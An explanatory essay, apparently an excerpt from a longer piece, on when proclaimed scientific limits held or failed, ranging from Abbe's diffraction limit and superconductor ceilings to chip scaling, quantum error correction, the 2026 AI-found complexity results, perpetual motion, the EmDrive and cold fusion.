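In 1994 Stefan Hell, a German physicist, and Jan Wichmann proposed a way past Abbe's limit using visible light, called stimulated emission depletion, or STED. A biologist attaches a fluorescent dye to the sample. One laser beam makes the dye molecules glow in a spot about 200 nanometres across, no smaller than Abbe's formula allows. A second beam, shaped like a ring with a dark centre, forces the excited molecules it reaches to give up their energy at once as light of the same colour as that beam. A filter removes this light. Only molecules near the dark centre still glow in the dye's usual colour. The microscope moves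 both beams across the sample and records the glow point by point.

The ring obeys Abbe's formula too, so its dark centre is not especially small. But close to the centre its brightness grows as the square of the distance, so turning up the beam brings the zone where it can switch molecules off further inward. The resolution becomes roughly

$d = \dfrac{\lambda}{2n\sin\alpha\sqrt{1+I/I_s}}$

where $I$ is the brightness of the ring and $I_s$ the brightness that switches off about half the molecules. A ring 100 times brighter than $I_s$ improves 180 nanometres to 18. This formula has no lower limit, although in practice strong light destroys the dye. In 2009 Hell's group resolved single defects in a diamond to about 6 nanometres, and in 2014 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

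Abbe's formula is still correct for both beams. What Hell avoided was an assumption behind its use, that all the molecules the light reaches will respond alike, so that only focusing can tell neighbours apart. Abbe had left room for something of the kind. In the 1870s he wrote that people might one day pass the limit by processes not yet known, with instruments that shared little with the microscope except its name. (He was too cautious about the instruments, since a STED microscope has much the same lenses as any other.)

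### McMillan's highest temperature for superconductors

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, but only below a critical temperature, $T_c$, which for most metals is within ten degrees of absolute zero. According to the theory that John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published in 1957, this happens because electrons form pairs. A passing electron pulls the surrounding atoms slightly towards it, and the distortion attracts a second electron. In 1968 William McMillan, of Bell Laboratories, derived a formula for $T_c$ from an extended version of this theory:

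$T_c = \dfrac{\Theta}{1.45}\exp\left[-\dfrac{1.04(1+\lambda)}{\lambda-\mu^*(1+0.62\lambda)}\right]$

Here $\Theta$ measures how fast the atoms vibrate, $\lambda$ (no longer a wavelength) measures how strongly the electrons interact with the vibrations, and $\mu^*$ measures how strongly the electrons repel one another.

It looks as though $T_c$ could be raised indefinitely by making the atoms vibrate faster and interact more strongly with the electrons. McMillan noticed that the two goals conflict. Within a family of similar materials, a softer crystal has a larger $\lambda$ but slower vibrations, and $\Theta$ falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. Ignoring the repulsion and rounding 1.04 to 1, $T_c$ is then proportional to

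$\dfrac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\,e^{-(1+\lambda)/\lambda}$

which is highest at $\lambda = 2$. It is about 14% lower at $\lambda = 1$ and 9% lower at $\lambda = 4$. From this peak McMillan estimated the highest possible $T_c$ for several families: about 9 kelvin for alloys of lead, 22 for those of niobium, and 40 for compounds like vanadium silicide. He had made estimates about particular families, but as the record crept up to 23 kelvin in 1973 and stayed there, many physicists came to think of 30 or 40 kelvin as the ceiling for superconductors in general.

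In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found that a ceramic of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen began to lose its electrical resistance at around 30 kelvin. Early the next year groups led by Maw-Kuen Wu and Paul Chu replaced the lanthanum with yttrium and reached 93 kelvin. Liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 kelvin and is far cheaper than liquid helium, could therefore cool the new material enough. By 1993 a copper oxide containing mercury superconducted at about 133 kelvin.

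McMillan's ceiling failed in more than one way. It was partly a mathematical artefact, because he had fitted his formula to calculations for weak and moderate interactions, and the peak lay outside that range. In 1975 Philip Allen and Robert Dynes showed that the formula underestimates $T_c$ for large $\lambda$. Within a family of materials, $T_c$ levels off as $\lambda$ increases instead of falling. Their result removed the peak at $\lambda = 2$ eleven years before the discovery of copper oxide superconductors.

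The ceiling also assumed that vibrating atoms hold the pairs together. Most physicists doubt that vibrations alone can explain the copper oxides, although they have not agreed on what does. And even where vibrations are responsible, the ceiling applied only to the families McMillan had considered. Hydrogen atoms are so light that they vibrate much faster than those of niobium or vanadium. In 2015 Mikhail Eremets and colleagues in Mainz found superconductivity at 203 kelvin in hydrogen sulphide under about one and a half million atmospheres. Neil Ashcroft had predicted that metallic hydrogen would superconduct at high temperatures in 1968, the year of McMillan's paper. (Claims of superconductivity at room temperature and ordinary pressure have fared much worse.)

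Abbe's formula survived, but the general ceiling on superconductors was false. Nobody had proved the ceiling; people had extrapolated it from the materials they knew, and they trusted it partly because the formula behind it looked exact.

### The predicted end of chip scaling

From the 1960s, chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, mainly by making the transistors smaller. Engineers many times predicted the end of this trend, known as Moore's law. In *Limits on fundamental limits to computation* (2014), the computer scientist Igor Markov reviewed proposed limits, from manufacturing and energy to the design of algorithms, and described how engineers had got round some of them. He distinguished tight limits, which are close to what engineers can achieve, from loose ones, which are far from it.

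Manufacturers print chip patterns with light, so the reasoning behind Abbe's limit applies to them too. The half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next, can be no smaller than a quarter of the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture. Manufacturers lowered this limit by shortening the wavelength and increasing the numerical aperture.

| Light source | Wavelength (nm) | Numerical aperture | Smallest half-pitch in one exposure (nm) |
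|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraviolet laser, lens in air | 193 | 0.93 | 52 |
| The same laser, water under the lens | 193 | 1.35 | 36 |
| Extreme ultraviolet | 13.5 | 0.33 | 10 |
| Extreme ultraviolet, newer mirrors | 13.5 | 0.55 | 6 |

The formula limits only a single exposure, so manufacturers also printed a second set of lines between the first. With lasers and water, they made features well below 36 nanometres for years while they waited for extreme ultraviolet machines, which reached mass production around 2019.

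Another predicted end concerned the gate oxide, a layer of silicon dioxide that insulates the electrode controlling the transistor. In 1999 David Muller and colleagues at Bell Laboratories measured how far the electronic states of the silicon spill into this layer. They concluded that it could not work below 0.7 nanometres, about four silicon atoms, and that the roughness of real layers raised the limit to 1.2. On the trend of the time, the industry would need a layer thinner than one nanometre by 2012. But a transistor does not need a thin layer as such. It needs a large capacitance per unit area, which is

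$C/A = \kappa\varepsilon_0/t$

where $t$ is the thickness, $\varepsilon_0$ a constant and $\kappa$ a property of the material. Silicon dioxide has a $\kappa$ of 3.9 and hafnium oxide of about 20, so three nanometres of hafnium oxide do the work of 0.6 nanometres of silicon dioxide and leak far less. Intel began selling chips with a hafnium-based layer in 2007. Muller's limit on silicon dioxide still holds.

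Engineers have had less luck with a limit on voltage. To cut the current through a conventional transistor tenfold, the gate voltage has to change by at least

$\dfrac{k_BT}{q}\ln 10$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, $T$ the temperature and $q$ the charge of the electron. At room temperature this is about 60 millivolts. The heat of the chip gives some electrons enough energy to cross a barrier that is meant to stop them, so if the operating voltage is too low, the transistor never properly turns off. In the mid-2000s voltages nearly stopped falling. Faster chips would have overheated, and clock speeds, which had risen for decades, stalled at a few gigahertz. Designers put several processors on each chip instead, which helps only with work that can be divided up. The 60 millivolts assume that electrons climb over the barrier. In some experimental transistors they tunnel through it, but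 these have carried too little current to replace the usual kind.

Landauer's limit is also about heat. Erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ must release at least $k_BT\ln 2$ of energy, or about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature. Working chips use thousands of times more per operation. The limit may well be unbreakable for any machine that erases information, but it is loose in Markov's terms, and it would not have helped forecast the chips of the past fifty years.

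By 2026 scaling had slowed a great deal but not stopped. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC started mass production of its "2-nanometre" generation in late 2025, using a new type of transistor whose gate surrounds the channel. The name doesn't match any dimension on the chip, and even the most closely spaced wires are some 20 nanometres apart. TSMC says a typical chip is at least 15% denser than in the generation of two years earlier, whereas Moore's law would require a gain of 100%. Its standard memory cell did not shrink between the generation of 2020 and the main one of 2023. Much of the progress now comes from stacking chips and packing several together. The size of silicon atoms is fixed, and a line 10 nanometres wide is already fewer than twenty repeats of the crystal across.

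People who predicted that transistors would stop shrinking were often right about the limit they named, but they wrongly assumed that manufacturers would keep using the same light, insulator or transistor shape.

### Does noise forbid quantum computers?

A few physicists still question whether a large quantum computer can work. Its basic unit is the qubit, a physical system such as a single ion that can be in a combination of two states, 0 and 1. Qubits can also be entangled, which means that their states are linked and can't be fully described one qubit at a time. A large enough machine could, among other things, factor numbers that no ordinary computer can. But qubits are fragile. On good machines, about one in a thousand operations on a pair of qubits goes wrong, and a useful computation may need billions of operations.

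The proposed remedy is quantum error correction. Engineers spread the information of one logical qubit over many physical ones, and repeatedly measure checks that reveal errors without revealing the information itself. In the late 1990s several groups proved the threshold theorem. If errors are rarer than some fixed rate, and if they are local enough and only weakly correlated, adding physical qubits can make logical errors as rare as one likes. For a common type of code the logical error rate is roughly proportional to

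$(p/p_{th})^{(d+1)/2}$

where $p$ is the physical error rate, $p_{th}$ the threshold, and $d$ the distance of the code, which grows with the number of qubits. If $p$ is half of $p_{th}$, every increase of two in $d$ halves the logical error rate. Above the threshold, a larger code only makes things worse.

Earnshaw's theorem rules out stable levitation using only fixed magnets, but engineers have levitated objects with systems that its assumptions don't cover. The threshold theorem proves that reliable quantum computing is possible if errors are rare enough and meet certain other conditions. Sceptics question whether the errors in real devices meet those conditions.

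The best-known sceptic of quantum computing is the Israeli mathematician Gil Kalai, who has two main arguments. One, developed from his 2014 work with Guy Kindler, concerns quantum computers without error correction. In *The Argument against Quantum Computers* (2019), Kalai argued that at a constant error rate these machines are computationally very weak, because noise destroys the complicated part of their output and leaves something an ordinary computer can imitate. He concluded that they will never beat ordinary computers, and that good error correction is also out of reach because it requires even better control of noise than beating ordinary computers does. He predicted that groups around the world would fail at both.

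Within months, Google announced that its 53-qubit processor had taken 200 seconds to do a task that the company estimated would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. Kalai acknowledged in *The Argument against Quantum Computers, the Quantum Laws of Nature* (2020) that the claim challenged his argument. Other researchers later found ways to do the same task on ordinary machines in hours or less, though Google and others have since announced harder tasks. Kalai has also disputed the data. In *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (2026), he finds no conclusive evidence that anyone can pass even a much easier test with 20 qubits when ordinary computing is kept from influencing the calibration and the choice of data.

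Kalai's other argument is a conjecture, first published in 2006, that challenges the assumption that errors are only weakly correlated. Suppose an engineer entangles qubits 1 and 3 indirectly, with one gate between 1 and 2 and another between 2 and 3, followed by a measurement of qubit 2. Each gate has a small probability $t$ of scrambling both of its qubits completely. In the standard noise model, noise scrambles 1 and 3 jointly, whatever state they started in, only if both gates fail. This has probability $t^2$, or one in 40,000 if $t$ is 0.5%. Kalai conjectures that whenever two physical qubits are entangled, by whatever route, the chance of a joint scrambling stays close to $t$, which here is about one in 200.

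The consequences for a large machine would be severe. Kalai proves that if every pair of qubits is subject to joint errors at a rate of $t/3$ per round, then for a large number of qubits the chance that at least a fraction $s$ of them are hit in the same round is no less than about

$\dfrac{1-2s}{3(1-s)}\,t$

for any $s$ below one half. With $t$ at 0.5%, at least a quarter of all the qubits would be hit together about once in 900 rounds. If errors were independent, such a mass failure would become exponentially rarer as the machine grew. Under Kalai's conjecture its probability hardly changes, so larger codes stop helping.

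Kalai answers fifteen of his critics' objections in the 2026 paper. One is that noise cannot depend on whether two qubits are entangled. He replies that the processes that create entanglement could also create the correlated noise. Another is that experts have extended the threshold theorem to long-range noise. He answers that their results cover many weak interactions, not the strong correlations he has in mind. Other critics point out that the accuracy of a circuit falls with the number of gates exactly as it would if errors were independent. Kalai is right that this leaves the question open, because such measurements show how often circuits run without errors, and the dispute is about whether the errors that do occur are correlated.

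Kalai is less convincing when critics object that the noise he conjectures would be physically absurd for large entangled states. He answers that those states may then be unattainable. That answer is consistent, but he could give it to any theoretical objection of this type, so only experiments can settle the matter. He also concedes that the conjecture does not identify the physical source of the noise, though he thinks much of it may come from mechanisms experimentalists already know and regard as engineering difficulties. He found the conjecture by asking what kind of noise would defeat error correction, and he does not think it should by itself change anyone's mind about quantum computers.

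Experiments have since gone better than Kalai predicted in 2019. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) lists the main steps. In an experiment published in 2024, Google showed that the error rate of a stored logical qubit fell by a factor of about two each time the distance of the code rose, from 3 to 5 and then to 7. Quantinuum carried out logical operations while correcting errors in real time, and QuEra built a processor with 48 logical qubits that could detect errors. Google's team also tested a simpler code, which protects against only one type of error, and found that correlated bursts of errors set a floor on the error rate. These bursts occurred only about once an hour, or once in three billion cycles. The simpler code needs little entanglement, so this result does not directly test Kalai's conjecture.

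In September 2026 Quantinuum published *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues, 2026), which reports results from Helios, a processor with 98 trapped ions. The team stored two logical qubits in 10 physical qubits and then in 20. The error rate per logical qubit and cycle fell from 21 in 100,000 to 4.6 in 100,000 (95% confidence interval about 2 to 11 in 100,000). Random operations on the two logical qubits failed 2.8 times in 10,000, compared with 12 times in 10,000 for the same kind of operation on bare physical qubits. The team got these results without discarding runs that looked bad, but it had to deal with correlated errors. An ion sometimes leaks out of the two states it is supposed to use and then spoils one operation after another until something resets it.

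Kalai's simple model allows a rough check of his conjecture against these numbers. In the model, the chance that three or more of 20 qubits are hit in one round is at least about $0.31t$. If $t$ is 0.1%, close to the error rate of bare operations on Helios, that is at least about 31 rounds in 100,000. The code is guaranteed to correct only two faults at a time, yet the whole block of two logical qubits failed in only about 9 rounds in 100,000. This counts somewhat against the conjecture but doesn't refute it, because some triple hits do no harm and Kalai requires only that the joint error rate be "comparable" to that of a gate, which leaves room for a factor of three.

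News from November 2026 supports the same conclusion. Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, reported a record-low failure rate of 0.0005% on Helios, though this may not measure the same thing as the September figure. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reported that Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase had run an optimisation algorithm on 12 logical qubits built from 97 physical ones. The researchers did not claim that the full computation was fault-tolerant. Berthusen and colleagues think that the first useful computations need logical error rates between one in a million and one in a hundred million, and factoring needs much lower rates.

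A direct test of the conjecture would need three or four qubits. An experimenter would entangle two of them through a third, feed in sixteen starting states, reconstruct the noise and see whether the joint error is closer to $t$ or to $t^2$. Kalai accepts that few experimenters will run this test, because they think the conjecture is unlikely. They are probably right to doubt it on present evidence. No law of nature is known to forbid large quantum computers, and the codes have so far improved with size roughly as the theorem predicts. But the codes tested are small, and a floor on the error rate could still appear in larger ones.

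### Two limits in mathematics

In autumn 2026 AI systems settled two old questions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. These questions concern mathematical rather than physical possibility, because they ask how many steps any procedure must take, whatever machine carries it out. Experts had been confident about both answers without having a proof, and they were wrong both times. One problem takes fewer steps than they expected, and the other takes more.

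The first question is about 3-SAT, the puzzle of deciding whether $n$ true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition names three variables and requires at least one of them to have a stated value, for instance "$a$ is true, or $b$ is false, or $c$ is true". A computer can try every combination of values, but there are $2^n$ of them, or about $10^{30}$ for 100 variables. Cleverer methods reduce the time to about $1.31^n$, or $2^{0.39n}$, which is still exponential.

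In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that there is some constant $c$ above zero such that every method for solving the logic problem 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps. Under this hypothesis, researchers might reduce $c$, but never to zero. The hypothesis became a standard assumption, from which researchers derived limits for many other problems. One was that the obvious way of searching a network for $k$ points that are all connected to each other is essentially the best.

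In late October 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic released proofs that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits the discovery to an internal Claude model. Both companies supplied versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that matters little, OpenAI's algorithm takes

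$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$

steps, where the $O$ hides a constant. The fraction $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the exponent eventually falls below $cn$ for any $c$, however small. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and a month later Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, described another.

The fraction shrinks very slowly. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, it is still 0.97 for a puzzle with a million variables, so the older method, at 0.39, is far faster. The new method overtakes it only when $n$ reaches about $10^{168}$, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Although the limit was false, practically nothing that it seemed to rule out has become feasible.

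The limits that people derived from the conjecture have lost that support, but some may still be true for other reasons. Fortnow points out that the algorithm does not help with the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The algorithm also does not affect the more famous conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that no method solves 3-SAT in a time that grows only as a fixed power of $n$.

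The second question is about multiplying square matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each entry in the product of two $n$ by $n$ matrices combines a row of one with a column of the other, and the usual method takes about $n^3$ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply two 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method to larger matrices, by splitting each into four blocks and each block into four again, reduces the total to about $n^{2.81}$. The lowest power that any method can approach is called the exponent of matrix multiplication, or $\omega$. By 2024 researchers had shown that $\omega$ is at most about 2.371. It cannot be less than 2, because the product has $n^2$ entries.

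Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues expressing extreme confidence in this over the decades. He was sceptical because he saw no strong argument for it, though he had none against it either.

In October 2026 OpenAI released a method for multiplying matrices with exponent 9/4, or 2.25, and mathematicians soon re-proved it in several ways. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. Maier (2026) outlines the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. A faster method could be used repeatedly to compress networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, until the networks were smaller than a separate theorem allows. The proof also shows that multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications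 or divisions. For matrices with 10,000 rows that is half a billion, compared with a trillion for the usual method.

Before October, optimists about matrix multiplication and pessimists about 3-SAT had much the same kind of evidence. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reproduces a document written two years earlier on why people believed in two similar limits, which also fell that October. One limit was on how fast you can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other was on how fast you can find the shortest routes between all points in a network. The writer cited many people's failure to find faster methods, along with personal opinion, but already conceded that the failures were not mathematical evidence. Failed attempts are some evidence of a limit, but they mostly show the weakness of the methods people have tried, and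 all those attempts may have missed the same thing.

Now that the exponent of matrix multiplication has been proved, looking for an exact general method with exponent 2.2 is pointless. No physical limit is quite as certain, because even the conservation of energy rests on measurement. But the theorem assumes exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices, using arithmetic on their entries. Faster methods exist for matrices that are mostly zeros, and may also be possible when an approximate answer is acceptable.

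Ways around a limit are easier to find when the limit has been proved, because a proof states its assumptions. Anyone who read Abbe's derivation closely could have asked what would happen if neighbouring molecules behaved differently, though it took 121 years for someone to propose a practical way to make them do so. Physicists who believed in a general ceiling of 40 kelvin had no derivation, only a formula for some families of metals and a long run of disappointing experiments. They could not have listed the conditions under which the ceiling would fail, so they had little basis for judging how likely a new material was to break it.

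## When has "impossible" been the right verdict?

The general ceiling on superconductors turned out to be wrong because nobody had ever derived it. The verdict against perpetual motion has lasted, although the people who first declared it had no complete derivation either. In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine machines whose inventors claimed perpetual motion. It argued that a driving force can only produce an effect equal to itself, and added that the search had ruined more than one family. In the same resolution it refused to examine new attempts at three ancient geometry problems: doubling the cube, trisecting the angle and squaring the circle. All four verdicts have held. Physicists had established the conservation of energy by about 1850, and by 1882 mathematicians had proved that ruler and compasses cannot solve any of the three problems.

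### Perpetual motion

One popular design for a perpetual motion machine is a wheel with weights on hinged arms. The arms swing outward on the side going down, where the weights gain leverage, and fold inward on the side coming up. The wheel does not keep turning, because more of the weights are on the rising side at any moment, which makes up for their shorter leverage. An inventor can respond with another arrangement, and then someone has to find the fault in that one.

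Conservation of energy removes the need to look for the fault. Let $E_{in}$ be the energy that enters a machine during one full turn, $\Delta E$ the change in the energy stored inside it, and $W$ the work it does. Then

$W = E_{in} - \Delta E$

After a full turn every part is back where it started, so $\Delta E$ is zero. If the machine has no fuel or other supply, $E_{in}$ is zero too, and so is $W$. The argument doesn't depend on wheels or weights, so it also applies to magnets, floats and springs.

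Some inventors accept this and propose a ship that draws heat from the sea and turns all of it into motion. That would conserve energy but break the second law of thermodynamics. An engine working between a hot source at temperature $T_h$ and a cold one at $T_c$ (both measured from absolute zero) can turn at most a fraction $1 - T_c/T_h$ of the heat into work. That fraction is zero when everything is at the same temperature. Small experimental power stations in Hawaii and Japan run on the heat of the sea, but they use the difference between warm surface water and cold deep water, which allows them to turn at most about 7% of the heat into work.

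The United States Patent and Trademark Office has a gentler rule than the Paris Academy. It does not ordinarily ask inventors for a working model, but its manual for examiners makes an exception for perpetual motion. The rule is sensible because anyone with a working machine can easily satisfy it, and it protects the office if the physicists turn out to be wrong. When Joseph Newman, an inventor from Mississippi, sued after the office refused him a patent, the National Bureau of Standards tested his machine in 1986 and found that it always gave out less energy than it took in.

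Patent examiners sometimes miss impossible inventions. SatNews' *Quantum Dynamics Enterprises granted U.S. Patent for mechanical propellant-less propulsion system* (2025) carries a company's announcement of a patent on a drive that would move a vehicle without expelling anything. Such a drive would violate the conservation of momentum. It would also be a perpetual motion machine. If it gives a thrust of $k$ newtons for each watt of power $P$, a vehicle moving at speed $v$ gains energy at a rate of $kPv$, which is more than the power supply delivers once $v$ exceeds $1/k$. A lamp shining backwards avoids both problems, because light carries momentum away and gives so little thrust that $1/k$ is the speed of light, which no vehicle can reach.

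### The EmDrive

The best-tested drive of this kind is the EmDrive, which the British engineer Roger Shawyer proposed around 2001. It is a closed copper cone with microwaves bouncing around inside. Supporters claimed the microwaves push the cone along, although nothing leaves it.

In late 2016, White, March and colleagues at NASA reported thrust from a closed, cone-shaped cavity in *Measurement of Impulsive Thrust from a Closed Radio Frequency Cavity in Vacuum*. They mounted the 23-centimetre cone on one end of a pivoting arm in a vacuum chamber, switched on the microwaves and measured how far the arm swung. They reported 1.2 ± 0.1 millinewtons per kilowatt, about 360 times the push from a beam of light of the same power. With that much thrust per kilowatt, a spacecraft travelling faster than about 830 kilometres per second would gain kinetic energy faster than it used energy. The measured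 forces were tiny; a hundred micronewtons is the weight of ten milligrams.

| Power | Force pointing forward, three runs (micronewtons) | Force pointing in reverse, three runs (micronewtons) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 W | 48, 30, 53 | 40, 30, 30 |
| 60 W | 106, 91, 128 | 43, 83, 67 |
| 80 W | 76, 119, 117 | 74, 71, 69 |

White and colleagues gave each figure an uncertainty of 6 micronewtons, yet runs at nearly the same setting differed by as much as 43. The forward thrust was no higher at 80 watts than at 60. Something they did not control was evidently moving the arm about as much as the supposed thrust did. Heat was the obvious candidate, because the amplifier's heat sink expanded as it warmed, which shifted the arm's balance in the same direction as the supposed thrust and by slightly more. The group separated the two effects by assuming that heat moves the arm slowly and smoothly, while thrust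 moves it quickly. Their best evidence was a control test in which they pointed the cone along the arm, so that thrust could not turn the arm, and saw only slow drift. But remounting the cone also changed how heat shifted the balance.

Martin Tajmar's group at Dresden University of Technology built a balance that thermal expansion hardly affected, and put a battery on board so that no power cables could pull on it. *High-Accuracy Thrust Measurements of the EMDrive and Elimination of False-Positive Effects* (2021) reports no thrust over a wide band of frequencies. Any force was smaller than the push of a light beam of the same power, and at least a hundred times below the earlier claims. *In a comprehensive new test, the EmDrive fails to generate any thrust* (2021) gives Tajmar's explanation that heat had warped the fastenings of NASA's scale and moved its zero point. After critics objected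 to details of the test, his group changed the set-up and added a superconducting cavity and laser versions. *Thrust Measurements of Microwave-, Superconducting- and Laser-Type EMDrives* (2022) reports that none of them produced a net thrust above the balance's noise.

### Hafnium and gravitational waves

Hafnium-178m2 is an isomer, a nucleus stuck in a high-energy state, with a half-life of 31 years. A gram of it stores about 1.3 billion joules, as much as 300 kilograms of TNT. In 1999 Carl Collins, of the University of Texas at Dallas, and colleagues reported that X-rays from a dental machine had made a sample of less than a microgram emit about 4% more gamma rays. The Pentagon took an interest because hafnium would make a powerful bomb if X-rays could release its energy on demand.

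A team working at Argonne National Laboratory repeated the test with far more intense X-rays from a synchrotron. In 2001 it reported no extra decay and set a limit thousands of times below the effect Collins had claimed. A second search at lower X-ray energies also found nothing.

No conservation law forbids triggering an isomer. Physicists have done it with tantalum-180, using photons of about a million electronvolts, whereas those from the dental machine had less than a tenth of that. The sceptics' objection was that nuclei absorb such X-rays far too weakly to produce the reported effect. That is a quantitative argument about one method, and the measurements confirmed it. They leave open whether some other trigger would work. (Someone would still have to make the isomer, a gram of which takes more energy to produce than it gives back.)

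In 2008 US intelligence officials asked JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government on defence, about high-frequency gravitational waves. Enthusiasts had proposed using these ripples in space for communication through the Earth, imaging and propulsion, and officials wondered whether a foreign power might develop the technology first. JASON answered that the threat was not credible, and that the analysis behind one proposed detector was wrong by many orders of magnitude.

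A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. Microwaves crossing a magnetic field turn into gravitational waves, but only a fraction

$\dfrac{4\pi G B^2L^2}{\mu_0c^4}$

of them do so, where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $B$ the strength of the field, $L$ its length, $\mu_0$ a magnetic constant and $c$ the speed of light. For a field of 10 tesla, several times that of a typical hospital scanner, and a length of 10 metres, the fraction is about $8\times10^{-34}$. A megawatt of microwaves at 5 gigahertz would yield roughly one quantum of gravitational radiation an hour. A receiver that used the same effect in reverse would miss nearly all of these, and its operators would wait about $10^{29}$ years for the first signal.

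Bethe and Peierls reasoned similarly about the neutrino, and a far stronger source proved them wrong. But even a source ten million times as strong would only cut the wait here to $10^{22}$ years. The detection of gravitational waves in 2015 did not help either, because those waves came from two colliding black holes, each about thirty times as heavy as the Sun. Official interest continued after JASON's verdict. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *High-Frequency Gravitational Wave Communications* belongs to a series of reports on advanced technology that the agency produced in the 2009 fiscal year.

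### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference in Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium collected in a palladium electrode, and they said the cell gave off far more heat than chemistry could explain. *Cold fusion remains elusive* (Greshko, 2019) recounts how other laboratories rushed to repeat the experiment and found neither the large amounts of heat nor many neutrons.

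The shortage of neutrons by itself weakened the claim of cold fusion. About half of fusions between deuterium nuclei release a neutron, so a watt of fusion heat should come with nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to give anyone standing beside the cell a fatal dose within hours.

Theory gave another reason for doubt. Two deuterium nuclei repel each other, and at low energy they fuse only by quantum tunnelling, which lets them pass through a barrier that they lack the energy to climb. The chance of this is roughly proportional to

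$e^{-\sqrt{E_G/E}}$

where $E$ is the energy of the collision and $E_G$ is 986 kiloelectronvolts (keV). At 6.5 keV the expression comes to about five in a million. At room temperature it is a decimal with more than two thousand zeros.

That figure is for bare nuclei. Electrons partly shield the nuclei from each other, and in 1989 Steven Koonin and Michael Nauenberg calculated that the two nuclei in an ordinary deuterium molecule fuse at a rate of $3\times10^{-64}$ per second. Although this was about ten billion times faster than an earlier estimate, a kilogram of deuterium would still undergo only one fusion in about $10^{30}$ years. Producing a watt of heat in an electrode would require a rate more than $10^{50}$ times higher.

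Even so, no law forbids fusion at room temperature. Physicists have observed it since 1956, when Luis Alvarez's group saw muons cause it. A muon is a particle like an electron but 207 times as heavy, and when it replaces an electron in a molecule, it draws the nuclei much closer together. Making muons takes too much energy for this process to yield power. The case against Pons and Fleischmann rested on the assumption that nothing in palladium has a comparable effect.

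From 2015, Google spent $10 million on a team of about thirty researchers to re-examine cold fusion. Their paper in *Nature*, *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues, 2019), reported no evidence of the effect. The team heated 420 samples of nickel powder in hydrogen, following a claim from Italy, and none clearly gave excess heat. They also fired deuterium at palladium wires for weeks, following a claim from Los Alamos, and found no excess of tritium, a product of fusion.

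They tested the original claim less thoroughly. Its defenders say the heat appears only when palladium holds at least seven deuterium atoms for every eight palladium atoms. Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019) reports that the team got past this threshold only twice in several dozen attempts. The team's results are strong evidence against the nickel and tritium claims, but they provide little evidence about palladium that holds this much deuterium.

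In 2025 Curtis Berlinguette's group in Vancouver published a positive fusion result in *Nature*. The group fired deuterium ions into one side of a piece of palladium, a method physicists have used since 1934 to produce some fusion, and used an electric current to push more deuterium in from the other side. Berlinguette, in *The Thunderbird Reactor*, reports that fusion increased by 15% and says that the device is not meant to generate energy. It produced less than a ten-billionth of the energy it used, according to Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025). The experiment shows that chemistry can raise a fusion rate by packing in more fuel. It does not vindicate Pons and Fleischmann, because an ion beam started the reactions and they did not have one.

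*Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* (Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues, July 2026) reports a stranger result. The team fired deuterium into palladium and titanium foils at energies from 6.5 keV down to 0.25 keV. Physicists already knew that electrons in a metal help fusion, and they model this by adding a "screening energy" to $E$ in the formula. At 1 keV, a screening energy of 0.1 keV multiplies the rate by 4.3 and one of 0.5 keV by 320, according to *Observation of Thermal Deuteron-Deuteron Fusion in Ion Tracks* (2024). With larger screening energies than these for palladium, the model fitted the new data above about 2.5 keV, but it failed below 2 keV because the fusion rate stopped falling. At the lowest energies, the rate was more than $10^{18}$ times what theory predicts for bare nuclei. That prediction is so close to zero that the measured rate is still far too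 low for power. When the beam was off, the detectors registered only background, even with the current still driving deuterium into the metal.

Karahadian and colleagues suspect that the plateau comes from strong screening in the foil's damaged surface, among other possible causes. Konrad Czerski, a physicist in Poland whose group had seen a similar plateau, argues instead in Physics World's *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils* that deuterium is fusing at ordinary thermal energies. In his account, each incoming ion heats a narrow track through the metal, where deuterium already present moves about and fuses. *Thermal deuteron-deuteron fusion in metallic targets* (2026) puts the average temperature of these tracks in zirconium at about 1,000 kelvin, millions of degrees cooler than a fusion reactor.

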